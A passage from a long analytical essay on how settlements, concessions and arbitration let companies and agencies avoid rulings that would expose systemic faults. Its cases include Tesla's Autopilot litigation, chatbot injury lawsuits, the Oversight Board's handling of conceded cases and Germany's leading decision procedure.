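The study is evidence for Galanter's prediction about repeat players, but judicial opinions cannot show how strong the settled claims were or why employers settled them. An employer that wanted only to save the cost of a trial would also tend to pay employees with good claims and fight the others. Albiston's mechanism works in either case, which makes it more worrying for an overseer, because the law can develop in the employer's favour even if the employer didn't plan it.

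Employers that use private arbitration have little reason to fear setting a precedent. In *Do the Haves Come Out Ahead in Alternative Justice Systems?*, Menkel-Meadow (1999) asked whether repeat players also have an advantage in private procedures such as arbitration.

Alexander Colvin's 2011 study of employment cases at the American Arbitration Association, a large private provider, found that employees won less often, and received smaller awards, against employers that had several cases there. Employees also did worse when the same arbitrator had handled more than one case involving the employer. Colvin's later work with Mark Gough also found an advantage for repeat employers.

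One explanation is that arbitrators favour employers who may hire them again. Another is that large employers have better lawyers or treat their staff more fairly, so fewer of the claims against them are good. Selective settlement could produce the same results. In an invented example, two employers each face 100 claims, of which 40 are good, and their arbitrators never make a mistake.

| | Occasional employer | Repeat employer |
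|---|---|---|
| Good claims settled | 16 | 30 |
| Bad claims settled | 24 | 10 |
| Claims left for the arbitrator | 60 | 60 |
| Good claims among those left | 24 | 10 |
| Employees' win rate | 40% | 17% |

Both employers settle 40% of claims, but employees win less than half as often against the repeat employer. The difference comes entirely from the repeat employer's skill in spotting good claims. An analyst who saw only the awards might wrongly conclude that the arbitrators were biased.

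Selective settlement explains less about why employees do worse when an arbitrator has dealt with the employer before, unless employers also settle differently depending on the arbitrator. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to know how strong the settled claims were and how much the employers paid. Even then, a skilled employer might be settling strong claims to avoid large awards rather than to hide a wider fault.

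### How strong is the evidence?

| Claim | Strength of evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Many cases against public bodies end without a ruling | Documented | Australian and British official figures, and Bondy and Sunkin's court sample |
| Claimants with solicitors usually gain from settling judicial reviews | Documented, but the study is from 2009 | Bondy and Sunkin's interviews |
| Settlements make published law more favourable to repeat players | Inferred | Albiston's analysis of opinions on one law |
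| Repeat employers do better in arbitration partly because they settle good claims | Possible, but not established | Lower win rates and awards, which have several explanations |
| Some organisations deliberately avoid rulings | Documented in a few cases | Robodebt's internal records |
| The share of settlements that organisations make for this reason | Unknown | Agencies rarely record their reasons, and outsiders rarely see the files |

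The share of settlements made to avoid a ruling is unknown but probably small. Most appeals depend on one person's circumstances, many forums cannot set a precedent, and organisations have many ordinary reasons to settle. Even a small share could do a lot of damage, though, because an agency may be able to keep a faulty rule hidden by conceding only the few complaints that would reveal it.

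## Which failures of AI products have been settled before a ruling?

Far fewer people have sued over AI products than have appealed benefit decisions, so the main cases can be described individually. The fullest record concerns Autopilot, a Tesla system that can steer and control speed but requires the driver to stay alert and in charge. Since 2023, Tesla has won two trials over Autopilot crashes, lost one, and settled at least six lawsuits over deaths before a jury verdict.

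### Tesla's trials and settlements

| When the case ended | What happened in the crash | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | A driver blamed Autopilot for a crash | Los Angeles jury found for Tesla |
| Late 2023 | A fatal crash in California, the first Autopilot death to reach a trial | Jury found for Tesla |
| April 2024 | Walter Huang's Model X hit a barrier in 2018 | Settlement the day before the trial was due to start |
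| July 2025 | Jeremy Banner died in a Model 3 in Florida in 2019 | Settlement |
| August 2025 | A Model S killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Florida in 2019 | Verdict of about $243 million against Tesla |
| September 2025 | A Model 3 hit a family's car in 2019, and 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado died | Confidential settlement about a month before trial |
| September 2025 | A Model S ran a red light in Gardena, California, in 2019 and killed two people | Confidential settlement about a month before trial |
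| Mid-2026 | A Model Y on Full Self-Driving killed Johna Story, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2023 | Settlement on undisclosed terms |
| September 2026 | Genesis Mendoza Martinez's Model S hit a parked fire truck in 2023 | Confidential settlement before trial |

The table leaves out some earlier settlements. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Washington Post, August 2025), Thadani and Siddiqui counted at least four before the Benavides trial. Courts also dismissed many of the lawsuits over Tesla crashes, according to Fortune (2025).

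Some of these settlements ended only part of a dispute. Carrier Management reports that the Gardena plaintiffs settled only with Tesla and that their case against the driver was set to continue. A jury in that trial might hear mostly about the driver's mistakes and very little about the software.

According to EVMagz, a Florida appeals court removed punitive damages, which punish serious misconduct, from the Banner case before Tesla settled it. Tesla still faced a claim for compensation, but fear of a very large punitive award cannot explain why it settled.

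### The $60 million offer

In April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was standing with her beside the SUV.

Her family and Angulo settled separately with McGee and sued Tesla. On 30 May 2025, about six weeks before the trial, they offered to settle with Tesla for $60 million. Electrek's *Tesla kept its promise not to settle* (2025) reports that they rejected a lower counter-offer from Tesla that included a non-disclosure agreement. They told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had passed up "a lot of money" because they wanted the public to know how Tesla had treated them. Galanter expected one-shotters in this situation to accept a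 settlement, as most of the other families did.

The jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages.

If Tesla had foreseen a $243 million award, refusing $60 million would have made financial sense only if it put its chance of losing below about 25% (60 ÷ 243), ignoring legal costs and the effect on other cases. That estimate was not absurd for a company that had won both of its earlier trials. But in late June, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the jury could consider punitive damages, which increased Tesla's risk. According to Electrek, Tesla had 30 days to accept the proposal, so it still had a few days left after the ruling.

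The plaintiffs have also asked for their legal fees from the date of the proposal, which they say Florida law entitles them to. Such a rule gives a company another reason to settle, even if it isn't worried about publicity.

### What the trial made public

The best evidence of what the car detected during the crash was a "snapshot", a package of camera and sensor data that the car uploaded to Tesla moments after the collision. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have this data. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that Tesla had received a copy on the day of the crash.

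Thadani and Siddiqui report that a hacker working from a forensic copy found the key data within minutes and used it to make a video of what the car had detected. Autopilot registered a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, while planning a path straight through the spot where the couple stood.

At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second, so these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also said the radar had picked up the SUV from more than 350 feet, which would be nearly four seconds before impact. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video helped the company because it showed McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. The jury's division of the blame is consistent with both arguments being true.

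The two sides never agreed on why the data had gone missing. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Tesla withdrew a technician's statement that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer that police brought to a service centre, because other evidence contradicted him. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety.

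Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data deliberately. She called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay what the search had cost the plaintiffs. They had asked for a default judgment or an order treating it as established that Autopilot was defective. She refused both, partly because they had the data three months before the trial.

Her refusal helped keep the question open for a public hearing. A default judgment, like the defaults at Appeals Centre Europe, would have let the plaintiffs win without a jury deciding whether Autopilot was defective.

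Some later reports make the dispute sound worse for Tesla than Bloom's order does. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* attributes an October 2025 finding of "willful" violations to the judge in this case. The finding appears to come from a different lawsuit, since the passages of the order that CleanTechnica (2025) reproduces apply Florida's state rules of procedure and Bloom sits in a federal court. In the state case, Tesla produced 123,000 pages of testing documents, photos and videos in July 2025, four days before a hearing and nearly two years after the court first ordered disclosure.

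The verdict is less informative than the evidence because juries do not normally explain their reasoning, so it is unclear which fault this one found. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* identifies two main theories: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and it did too little to make sure they were paying attention. The jury may also have been reacting to the missing data. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over it probably had a "significant impact on the verdict".

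A case like this was also unusually likely to succeed. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. The Marquette article explains that in most American states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing, even if the jury also blamed Tesla. Lawsuits by drivers' families are therefore a poor guide to how often Autopilot contributes to a death.

### What the settlements left out

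A trial over Mendoza Martinez's death would have examined Tesla's marketing as well as its software. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, reports that federal judge Vince Chhabria dismissed part of the case in May 2025 but let the fraudulent misrepresentation claims continue. He thought the name "Autopilot" was plausibly misleading, and that the family could sue over public statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, including one that the system was "probably better" than a human driver.

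That ruling was about whether the claim could go ahead. A jury would have had to decide whether the name and the statements misled Mendoza Martinez, and whether he relied on them. The answer could have mattered to many other customers, because Tesla had used the same name with them and Musk had spoken publicly.

No court examined a possible pattern of crashes into stationary fire trucks, either. Nayak (2023) listed a pending lawsuit over the death of Jenna Monet in 2019, when a Tesla hit a stationary fire truck on an Indiana freeway. Mendoza Martinez's car hit a parked fire truck on a California freeway more than three years later. Two crashes do not show a common cause, but an overseer looking for a systemic failure would want to compare the data from both.

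In Story's case, the public learned a good deal about the suspected fault without a trial. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation, based partly on public records, into whether sun glare can defeat the system's cameras. A federal safety investigation that began after the crash continued even after the settlement ended the family's lawsuit.

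### The Benavides appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supports Tesla in the case, listed the appeal as pending that summer, and the court seems not to have ruled by early December.

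In its post-trial motion, Tesla argued that no reliable expert evidence supported the verdict and that the plaintiffs' design-defect theories failed as a matter of law. The Chamber objects in its brief to a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not industry standard. The Washington Legal Foundation, which also supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, especially since the jury mostly blamed the driver.

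The attorneys general of the three states want the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The limit would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million, still nearly three times what the plaintiffs had been willing to accept.

Unlike a jury's verdict, an appeal ruling could be binding in later cases. If the Eleventh Circuit decided that a carmaker has no duty to restrict where drivers use a system like Autopilot, later plaintiffs would find it much harder to argue that such a duty exists. Tesla could therefore gain a favourable precedent from its worst defeat, which is what Galanter meant by playing for rules. The plaintiffs could still settle while the appeal is pending, and the court might then never rule.

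### Was Tesla avoiding a ruling?

Tesla told the court in the Huang case that it had settled to "end years of litigation", AP (2024) reported. Its reason for asking to keep the amount secret was more revealing. *Despite two previous court victories, Tesla settles third Autopilot liability case* (2024) quotes a Tesla lawyer's concern that people could see the figure "as evidence of Tesla's potential liability for losses". The filing specifically mentioned other potential claimants and their lawyers, according to CBT News (2024), and Tesla argued that publishing the sum could make later cases harder to settle.

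This is unusually direct evidence that a company valued secrecy because of its other cases. It does not show that Tesla thought Autopilot was defective, since a company that expected to win every trial might still want to hide what it had paid to settle.

Musk had promised otherwise in 2022. The Star's *Musk said he'd never settle an unjust legal case against him* (2023) quotes his tweet: "We will never surrender/settle an unjust case against us". Taken literally, the pledge would make each settlement an admission that the claim was just. A simpler explanation for the settlements is that Tesla weighs the costs and risks of each case, as other large companies do.

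Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, thinks the company has probably settled some cases to avoid a precedent. That is possible, but a jury trial would have threatened Tesla even without setting a precedent. Shareholders cited the Benavides verdict in a new lawsuit, and the lawyer for the Benavides plaintiffs said he would ask the next jury for more than a billion dollars. His next case was the Maldonado lawsuit, which Tesla settled within weeks, and avoiding another huge award would be reason enough to do so.

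The inference is strongest for Mendoza. The claim concerned statements Tesla had made to the public, a judge had let it proceed, and a trial would have put those statements before a jury. Huang's case supports the narrower inference that Tesla wanted to keep information from other claimants. The two September 2025 settlements show that Tesla did not want juries to decide those cases, but its reason may have been purely financial. Too little is known about the Banner and Story settlements to support either explanation.

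Tesla has fought some cases to a jury verdict, two in 2023 and a third in 2025, although it first tried to settle the third confidentially. This record could mean that Tesla settles its weakest cases and fights its strongest, or only that it disagreed with some plaintiffs about the settlement amount.

### Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users

Courts have had less time to work out how the law applies to chatbots, so each early ruling can have more influence. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology.

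In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and let her argue that the chatbot was a defective product. The companies had argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech, but Conway said she was not prepared to accept this at that stage.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. The court filings announcing the agreements did not give the terms. The settlements meant that no jury in these cases would decide whether the chatbot's design had contributed to a death, and no appeals court would review Judge Conway's approach to speech. Other judges can still read her ruling, but it is one trial judge's provisional view.

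The companies probably did not settle to protect the practice the families objected to, because Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The companies may have wanted to avoid damages, a distressing public trial or an adverse ruling on speech, but the settlements alone do not show which mattered most.

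The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint quoted his conversations with ChatGPT at length. In November, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product. Seven more lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users began in California courts that month.

Complaints like the Raines' can put evidence on the public record long before a trial, and a later settlement would not remove it. But the plaintiffs choose which conversations to quote, and they usually have only their own, which cannot show how often the model responds the same way to other users in distress. A court can order the company to produce that information, so a settlement before the company does so may hide more about a systemic failure than one reached just before trial.

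### Anthropic settled after a ruling

By contrast, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors came after a judge had ruled on much of the dispute. The authors had sued over the books Anthropic used to train its Claude models. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission, and that Anthropic could scan books it had bought. But he ruled that fair use did not cover the pirated copies it had downloaded to build a permanent library, and he left the damages for those copies to a trial.

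American copyright law generally allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work and reserves the highest awards for wilful infringement. For about 500,000 works, the total could have been anywhere from $375 million to $75 billion. A company facing damages in that range had a strong reason to settle even if it did not mind another ruling. The settlement came to about $3,000 per work.

The settlement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was avoiding a judgment on training, since it had already won that point and stressed this in its public statement about the deal. But settling also meant that neither side had to defend Alsup's reasoning on appeal, so Anthropic no longer risked a higher court reversing the part of the ruling in its favor.

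No appeals court ruled in this case on whether training on copyrighted books without permission is fair use, or on whether a developer can defend downloading pirated copies by pointing to the training it later used them for. Alsup's opinion can persuade other judges, but they do not have to follow it. His published reasons still gave authors and developers far more guidance than a confidential settlement would have.

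### Small claims and arbitration

Most buyers of a disappointing AI product have too little at stake to hire a lawyer on their own, but class actions let them sue together. In October 2026, an American appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Tesla customers in California to sue as a class over Tesla's claims about self-driving, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the customers have asked a larger panel of the court to reconsider.

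Without a class action, a customer may have to bring a claim alone. Marc Dobin, a lawyer in Washington state, paid $10,600 for Full Self-Driving and never received the features Tesla had promised. Thadani and Siddiqui report that an arbitrator awarded him a full refund in June 2025. The award did not oblige Tesla to refund anyone else, and it became widely known because Dobin talked to reporters.

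OpenAI's terms of December 2024 required American consumers to arbitrate nearly all disputes, unless they opted out within 30 days, and barred them from joining a class action. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 instead sent disputes to the courts in San Francisco.

OpenAI's clause was broad enough to cover a claim for serious injury, because it applied to any dispute about its services and made no exception for physical harm. However, a court might not enforce it in such a case. Children can often cancel their contracts, and relatives who bring their own claims may never have accepted the terms. A bystander like Benavides Leon has no contract with the company.

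A developer may try to force a case into arbitration even after a child has been seriously harmed. In September 2025, a mother told a US Senate hearing that Character.AI had tried this with her family's case because her son had accepted its terms when he was 15.

### When software handles the complaint

Companies increasingly let AI agents answer customers' complaints. An agent that can issue refunds can grant one before any employee has read the complaint, which could hide a fault from the company as well as from outsiders. In the invented benefit case, by contrast, the officer who paid Joan had to open her file.

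Suppose 10,000 people complain about an AI product in a month, and 200 of them describe the same dangerous fault. If the support agent closes 95% of complaints and passes on the rest regardless of content, employees see about 10 of the 200, mixed in with about 490 other complaints. If it recognises dangerous faults and passes all of those on, employees see all 200. If it passes on only customers who refuse a refund, employees might see hardly any, because customers who were scared but unharmed may accept the money.

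The total number of "resolved" complaints would look much the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the company would need people to read a random sample of the complaints the agent closed and count how many described a serious fault. It would also need to follow up with customers who gave up, since the agent may have recorded their silence as a success.

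## Can a forum rule on a case after the overseen party has given in?

Some forums can continue a case after the overseen party has given the claimant everything they wanted. The Oversight Board did so in one of its first cases. The Board is an independent body, funded by Meta through a trust, that reviews moderation decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts.

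### A post that Facebook had already restored

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture for a breast cancer campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. Software at Facebook, as Meta was then called, removed the picture for nudity, although the company's rules allowed such images for raising awareness of breast cancer.

Facebook restored the picture after the Oversight Board selected the case. The Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* records that the company had publicly welcomed the review but then asked the Board to drop the case as moot. The Board's charter lets people appeal if they disagree with Facebook's decision, and Facebook argued that nobody disagreed any longer.

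The Board replied that the charter requires a disagreement only at the moment when the user has exhausted Facebook's own appeals. It also gave reasons that other forums could use:

- If Facebook could end a case by correcting the error, the Board would become one more stage of Facebook's internal complaints process and lose its independence.
- Restoring the picture in December did not undo the harm, because it had been missing for the entire October campaign.
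- Facebook had promised to apply the Board's decisions to identical posts in similar contexts, so a ruling could help other users.
- The user deserved a full explanation, and a hearing allowed the Board to advise on Facebook's use of automation.

Facebook also wanted the Board to consider only whether the picture should be online, not whether software or a person had removed it. The Board could then have found only what Facebook had already admitted. Instead, it asked how the mistake had happened and learned that the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the image in Portuguese. Facebook's nudity rule treated female nipples more strictly than male ones, so the Board concluded that inaccurate enforcement fell mostly on women. It also found that Instagram's own guidelines did not mention the breast cancer exception.

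The Board recommended better recognition of text in images, notices telling users when software had removed a post, human review of some appeals, and an audit of automated removals. The audit was probably the most useful of these for detecting a systemic failure, because one picture could not show how often the software made this mistake. Facebook had discovered the error only because the Board picked the case.

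### Fifteen more breast cancer posts

The Board can examine very few cases this closely. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Thirty-two of the decisions were standard, 2 were expedited and 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses itself after the Board has selected a case.

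A concession by Meta does not prevent the Board from publishing a decision, but it often leads to a short summary decision instead of a full investigation. The Board does not invite public comments on summary decisions or treat them as precedents. This is a sensible way to save time on a simple mistake, but it is riskier if the mistake came from a fault that affects many other posts, since the Board may not look for the cause.

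In May 2025, the Board published decisions on fifteen Facebook and Instagram posts about breast cancer. The posts included drawings of symptoms, pictures of mastectomy scars and people's accounts of their own treatment. Meta acknowledged in its *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) that it had wrongly removed all fifteen as nudity and had restored them after the Board raised the cases.

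It is hard to tell how much the first ruling changed over the next four years. Meta improved its software's recognition of breast cancer text in images and sent more of these posts to human reviewers, so the ruling probably saved some posts. The fifteen removals show that Meta was still making the same kind of mistake, but not whether the mistake had become rarer, because the Board chose which posts to examine. Some of the removals may have had a different cause, such as a human reviewer who misunderstood the exception.

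Appeals Centre Europe dealt with a similar error in a dispute from Poland in March 2025. Facebook had removed an image of someone checking themselves for testicular cancer, although its nudity rules made an exception for self-examination. An overseer would need regular random samples of medical posts, and the share that Meta wrongly removed, to tell whether Meta was getting better at applying its medical exceptions.

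The Board checks whether Meta follows its advice. By August 2025, it had made 317 recommendations and could confirm from published information that Meta had fully or partly implemented 107 of them. Meta reported progress on another 89. Those figures measure whether Meta carried out the recommendations, which is easier to establish than whether users now suffer fewer errors.

### How the power to continue makes a fault harder to hide

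The invented agency from earlier has 100 good complaints against it, 10 of which would reveal its faulty rule. Suppose all 100 have reached a forum, and the agency concedes only those 10. A forum that has to close conceded cases will never learn about the rule, but one that can continue even a single conceded case will find it, whichever case it picks.

The agency could respond by conceding other complaints too. If it conceded 190 more and the forum picked five of the 200 at random, the chance of picking at least one revealing case would fall to about 23%. But the agency would have to pay 190 more people, and would still run that risk again every year.

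A forum that can rule on conceded cases should therefore look at them as well as contested ones. Better still, it could ask claimants which questions the agency refused to answer before conceding. None of this helps with complaints that the agency settles before they reach the forum, so the agency might start conceding earlier.

### Germany's leading decision procedure

German courts faced this problem after a large leak of Facebook data. Between January 2018 and September 2019, unknown people entered random telephone numbers into a Facebook tool for finding friends and collected the profiles that matched. In April 2021, the data of about 533 million users appeared online. Thousands of Germans sued Meta for compensation.

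Meta won most of the early cases. Freshfields (2024), the law firm that defended it, counted more than 6,000 complete dismissals in the lower courts and put the company's success rate above 85%. But the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, had not yet ruled.

Claimants then withdrew several appeals shortly before the court was due to hear them. Betriebs-Berater (2024), a legal journal, lists two withdrawals before a hearing on 8 October 2024 and a third before a hearing on 11 November. According to heise online's *Facebook*, Meta had offered the claimants settlements to avert a ruling by the highest court, and they had accepted. Freshfields, by contrast, wrote that Meta had been ready to appear in October and considered the claims unfounded.

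Both accounts could be true, because a company can prepare for a hearing and still prefer to avoid it. If heise is right, Meta had a good reason to settle. It was already winning in the lower courts, so a win in the highest court would have added little, while a loss could have revived thousands of claims.

German lawyers call such withdrawals "flight from the appeal", a term Allgayer mentioned in expert evidence to the German parliament. The government (Bundesregierung) had already proposed a remedy in its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines Leitentscheidungsverfahrens beim Bundesgerichtshof* (2023). The bill was a response to mass litigation, such as the claims over rigged diesel emissions, in which tactical withdrawals and settlements could prevent the Bundesgerichtshof from answering questions that kept coming up in the lower courts.

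Parliament changed the bill slightly before passing it. Under the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Leitentscheidungsverfahrens beim Bundesgerichtshof* (2024), the procedure has five steps:

1. Somebody brings an appeal that raises legal questions important to many other cases.
2. Once the other side has replied, or a month after it has received the grounds of appeal, the court may designate the appeal under section 552b of the civil procedure code. Its order sets out the facts and the questions.
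3. Lower courts may pause similar cases after hearing from the parties, unless one of them objects and shows weighty reasons. The government's bill would have required the parties' consent.
4. If nobody ends the appeal, the court decides it in the usual way.
5. If the appeal ends without a reasoned judgment, the court must answer the questions anyway. It gives its reasons in a "leading decision", without a hearing.

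A leading decision has no effect on the two parties' own dispute, so a claimant who has settled keeps the money. It does not formally bind other courts either, but Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new leading decision procedure in Germany’s Federal Court of Justice* (2024) predicts that lower courts will follow it almost as closely as if it were binding, because judges do not want their judgments overturned on appeal.

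German law already dealt with a defendant who admits the claim at this stage. The Bundesgerichtshof gives a judgment based on the admission, which needs no detailed reasons, only if the claimant asks for one. A claimant who wants a reasoned ruling can therefore choose not to ask. The new procedure covers claimants who would rather settle or withdraw.

### What happened in the first case

On 31 October 2024, the day the law took effect, the Bundesgerichtshof designated one of the remaining appeals against Meta, VI ZR 10/24, for a leading decision (*Leitentscheidungsverfahren zu Ansprüchen aufgrund eines Scraping-Vorfalls bei Facebook*, 2024). The judges asked whether Facebook's default setting, which let anyone find a user by telephone number, had broken data protection law, and whether losing control of personal data was enough to justify compensation. Another 25 appeals and several thousand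 cases in lower courts raised similar questions.

The judges did not consult the parties before designating the appeal. They reasoned that doing so would defeat the law's aim of getting a quick answer even when parties withdraw or settle. A party with advance notice could have ended the appeal before the order took effect.

This time, nobody withdrew or settled, so the court did not need to issue a leading decision and gave an ordinary judgment on 18 November. The Bundesgerichtshof (2024) held that loss of control over data can itself be harm, even if nobody has misused the data. It overturned part of a Cologne court's decision in Meta's favour, sent the case back, and indicated that about €100 might be appropriate compensation. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that users could now claim without proving a financial loss.

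The designation may be why the appeal was not withdrawn, because paying this claimant to withdraw could no longer have prevented the court from answering. But Voit's *Das Leitentscheidungsverfahren* (2025) points out that nobody outside the case knows whether the designation had this effect. Freshfields wrote that Meta welcomed the designation, and the claimant might have refused to settle anyway.

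It is unclear whether the court has designated another appeal since then. The government had expected about 25 leading decisions a year and planned to evaluate the law after five years. A low number would not prove that the law had failed, since parties may have stopped paying for withdrawals that no longer guarantee the court won't rule. Testing this would require comparing how often parties withdrew appeals in mass litigation before and after the change.

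The procedure has several gaps. Parties can still settle in the lower courts, or after an appeal begins but before the Bundesgerichtshof can designate the case. The law also excludes labour, social, administrative and tax courts, so it would not help with a disputed welfare benefit. The government argued that tactical withdrawals to prevent rulings did not occur in the same way in the highest labour and social courts, and that the facts of social cases usually differ from person to person.

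That second argument is weak where software makes the decisions. The same faulty rule can take benefits away from two claimants with different illnesses, incomes and families. Robodebt's victims had different work histories, but averaging their income raised the same legal question in each case.

A clear ruling also does not guarantee that companies will follow it. Voit gives the example of German banks. The Bundesgerichtshof ruled against them in 2021 over account fees they had no right to charge, but banks kept rejecting refund claims, and the court had to rule on the subject again in November 2024. Voit expects leading decisions to reduce the number of appeals, but not necessarily the total number of cases.

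### When American and European courts continue

American federal courts can decide only live disputes, so they could not issue a leading decision after both parties had left. But they make it hard for a defendant to end a lawsuit just by stopping the conduct that led to it. Under the doctrine of voluntary cessation, the defendant has to show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to start again.

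The Supreme Court applied this rule to the government in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued over being on the No Fly List, which bars people from flights. He alleged that FBI agents had offered to remove him if he became an informant. The government took him off the list in 2016 and argued that his case was moot. An official later declared that Fikre would not be put back on the list "based on the currently available information".

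The Court unanimously held that the government's declaration did not make the case moot, because it did not rule out putting Fikre back on the No Fly List if he did the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that a defendant could otherwise stop the challenged conduct when sued, wait for the court to dismiss the case, and then resume. The Court allowed Fikre's suit to continue without deciding whether the original listing was lawful.

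A broad enough promise can still end a case. In *Already v. Nike* (2013), Nike had accused a smaller shoe company of infringing a trademark, and the company replied that the trademark was invalid. Nike then promised never to sue the company over its current designs or similar ones, but did not make the same promise to other shoe companies. The Supreme Court accepted that the dispute was over, so no court decided whether the trademark was valid.

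The doctrine mainly protects claimants who might suffer the same treatment again. Joan, in the invented benefit case, might struggle to use it once the agency had paid her in full, unless she could show that the software was likely to score her again. The risk to other applicants on waiting lists would not normally be enough to let her claim continue. But if a judge had already certified a class action, the case could continue on behalf of the other members.

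A different rule applies when a court has already ruled and the parties want to erase the ruling as part of a settlement. In *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994), a lender had lost an important bankruptcy point in an appeals court. The two sides settled while the case was before the Supreme Court, and the lender asked the justices to erase the appeals court's ruling. They refused because precedents "are not merely the property of private litigants" and because a party that gives up its appeal by settling should not normally get the result it might have won by continuing.

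If Tesla settled the Benavides case now, it could not count on the appeals court to erase the trial judge's rulings. But the *Bancorp* decision allows exceptions, and some appeals courts give trial judges more freedom to withdraw their judgments after a settlement. The rule also doesn't help when the parties settle before a judge has ruled, because there is no ruling to preserve.

The European Court of Human Rights has a broader power to continue a case. It may close one once the parties have resolved the matter, but under Article 37 of the European Convention on Human Rights it must continue if respect for human rights requires it. Konstantin Markin, a divorced Russian serviceman with three children, had asked for the three years of parental leave available to servicewomen. After he complained to the court, the army made an exception and gave him the leave and some money, and the Russian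 government argued that the case should end.

The army had helped Markin without changing the rule for other fathers. The judges continued the case because the authorities had not acknowledged any violation of his rights and because the different treatment of men and women was a question of general interest. In 2012, they found the rule discriminatory. An overseer would want something close to this in Joan's case, although the judgment came more than five years after Markin received his leave.

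In *Salem* (1999), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, said that English judges could also hear a public law dispute that had become academic if there was a good public reason. Its example was a question of legal interpretation that did not depend on detailed facts and affected many similar cases. A question about a rule written into software might fit this description well, provided the claimant had found out what the rule was.

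### When there is no evidence to examine

The power to continue a case after the overseen party has given in is of little use to a forum that cannot find out what went wrong. Facebook told the Oversight Board that software had removed the Brazilian picture, which allowed the Board to examine the automation. If the overseen party supplies no information, a forum may be able to help the claimant without learning anything about the system.

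Appeals Centre Europe made 1,565 decisions between January and August 2025. In 52% of them, it decided for the user by default because the platform had not sent the content. It reviewed the content in the rest, overturning the platform in 25% of all decisions and upholding it in 23%. The Centre could report an overturn rate of 77% if it counted the defaults, but the rate was about 52% among the disputes where it reviewed the content.

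The defaults don't show whether the platforms' original decisions were right. A platform might have withheld the content because it expected to lose, objected to the process, or could not find the file. In many account suspension disputes, the platform could not identify the relevant moderation action or supply the content behind it. That suggests poor record-keeping in at least some cases, which is itself a fault worth investigating.

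The Centre's monthly decisions rose from 110 in July 2025 to 818 in August, after it began ruling by default for users whose platforms had sent nothing. Defaults made up about 72% of its decisions in the year to March 2026.

A default would be worse for the overseen party if the forum could treat missing evidence as a reason to keep investigating. The American rule on voluntary cessation works partly this way, because a defendant that explains too little has not shown that the dispute is over. But two justices in *Fikre* stressed that the government might not have to reveal classified information to meet its burden. Appeals Centre Europe cannot compel a platform to send anything, so it would need help from a regulator with that power.

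### Who should decide whether a case continues?

The best-known argument for rulings over settlements is *Against Settlement*, a 1984 essay by the American law professor Owen Fiss. Fiss was responding to a movement that wanted courts to encourage settlement. He called settlement "the civil analogue of plea bargaining" and gave four reasons to distrust it.

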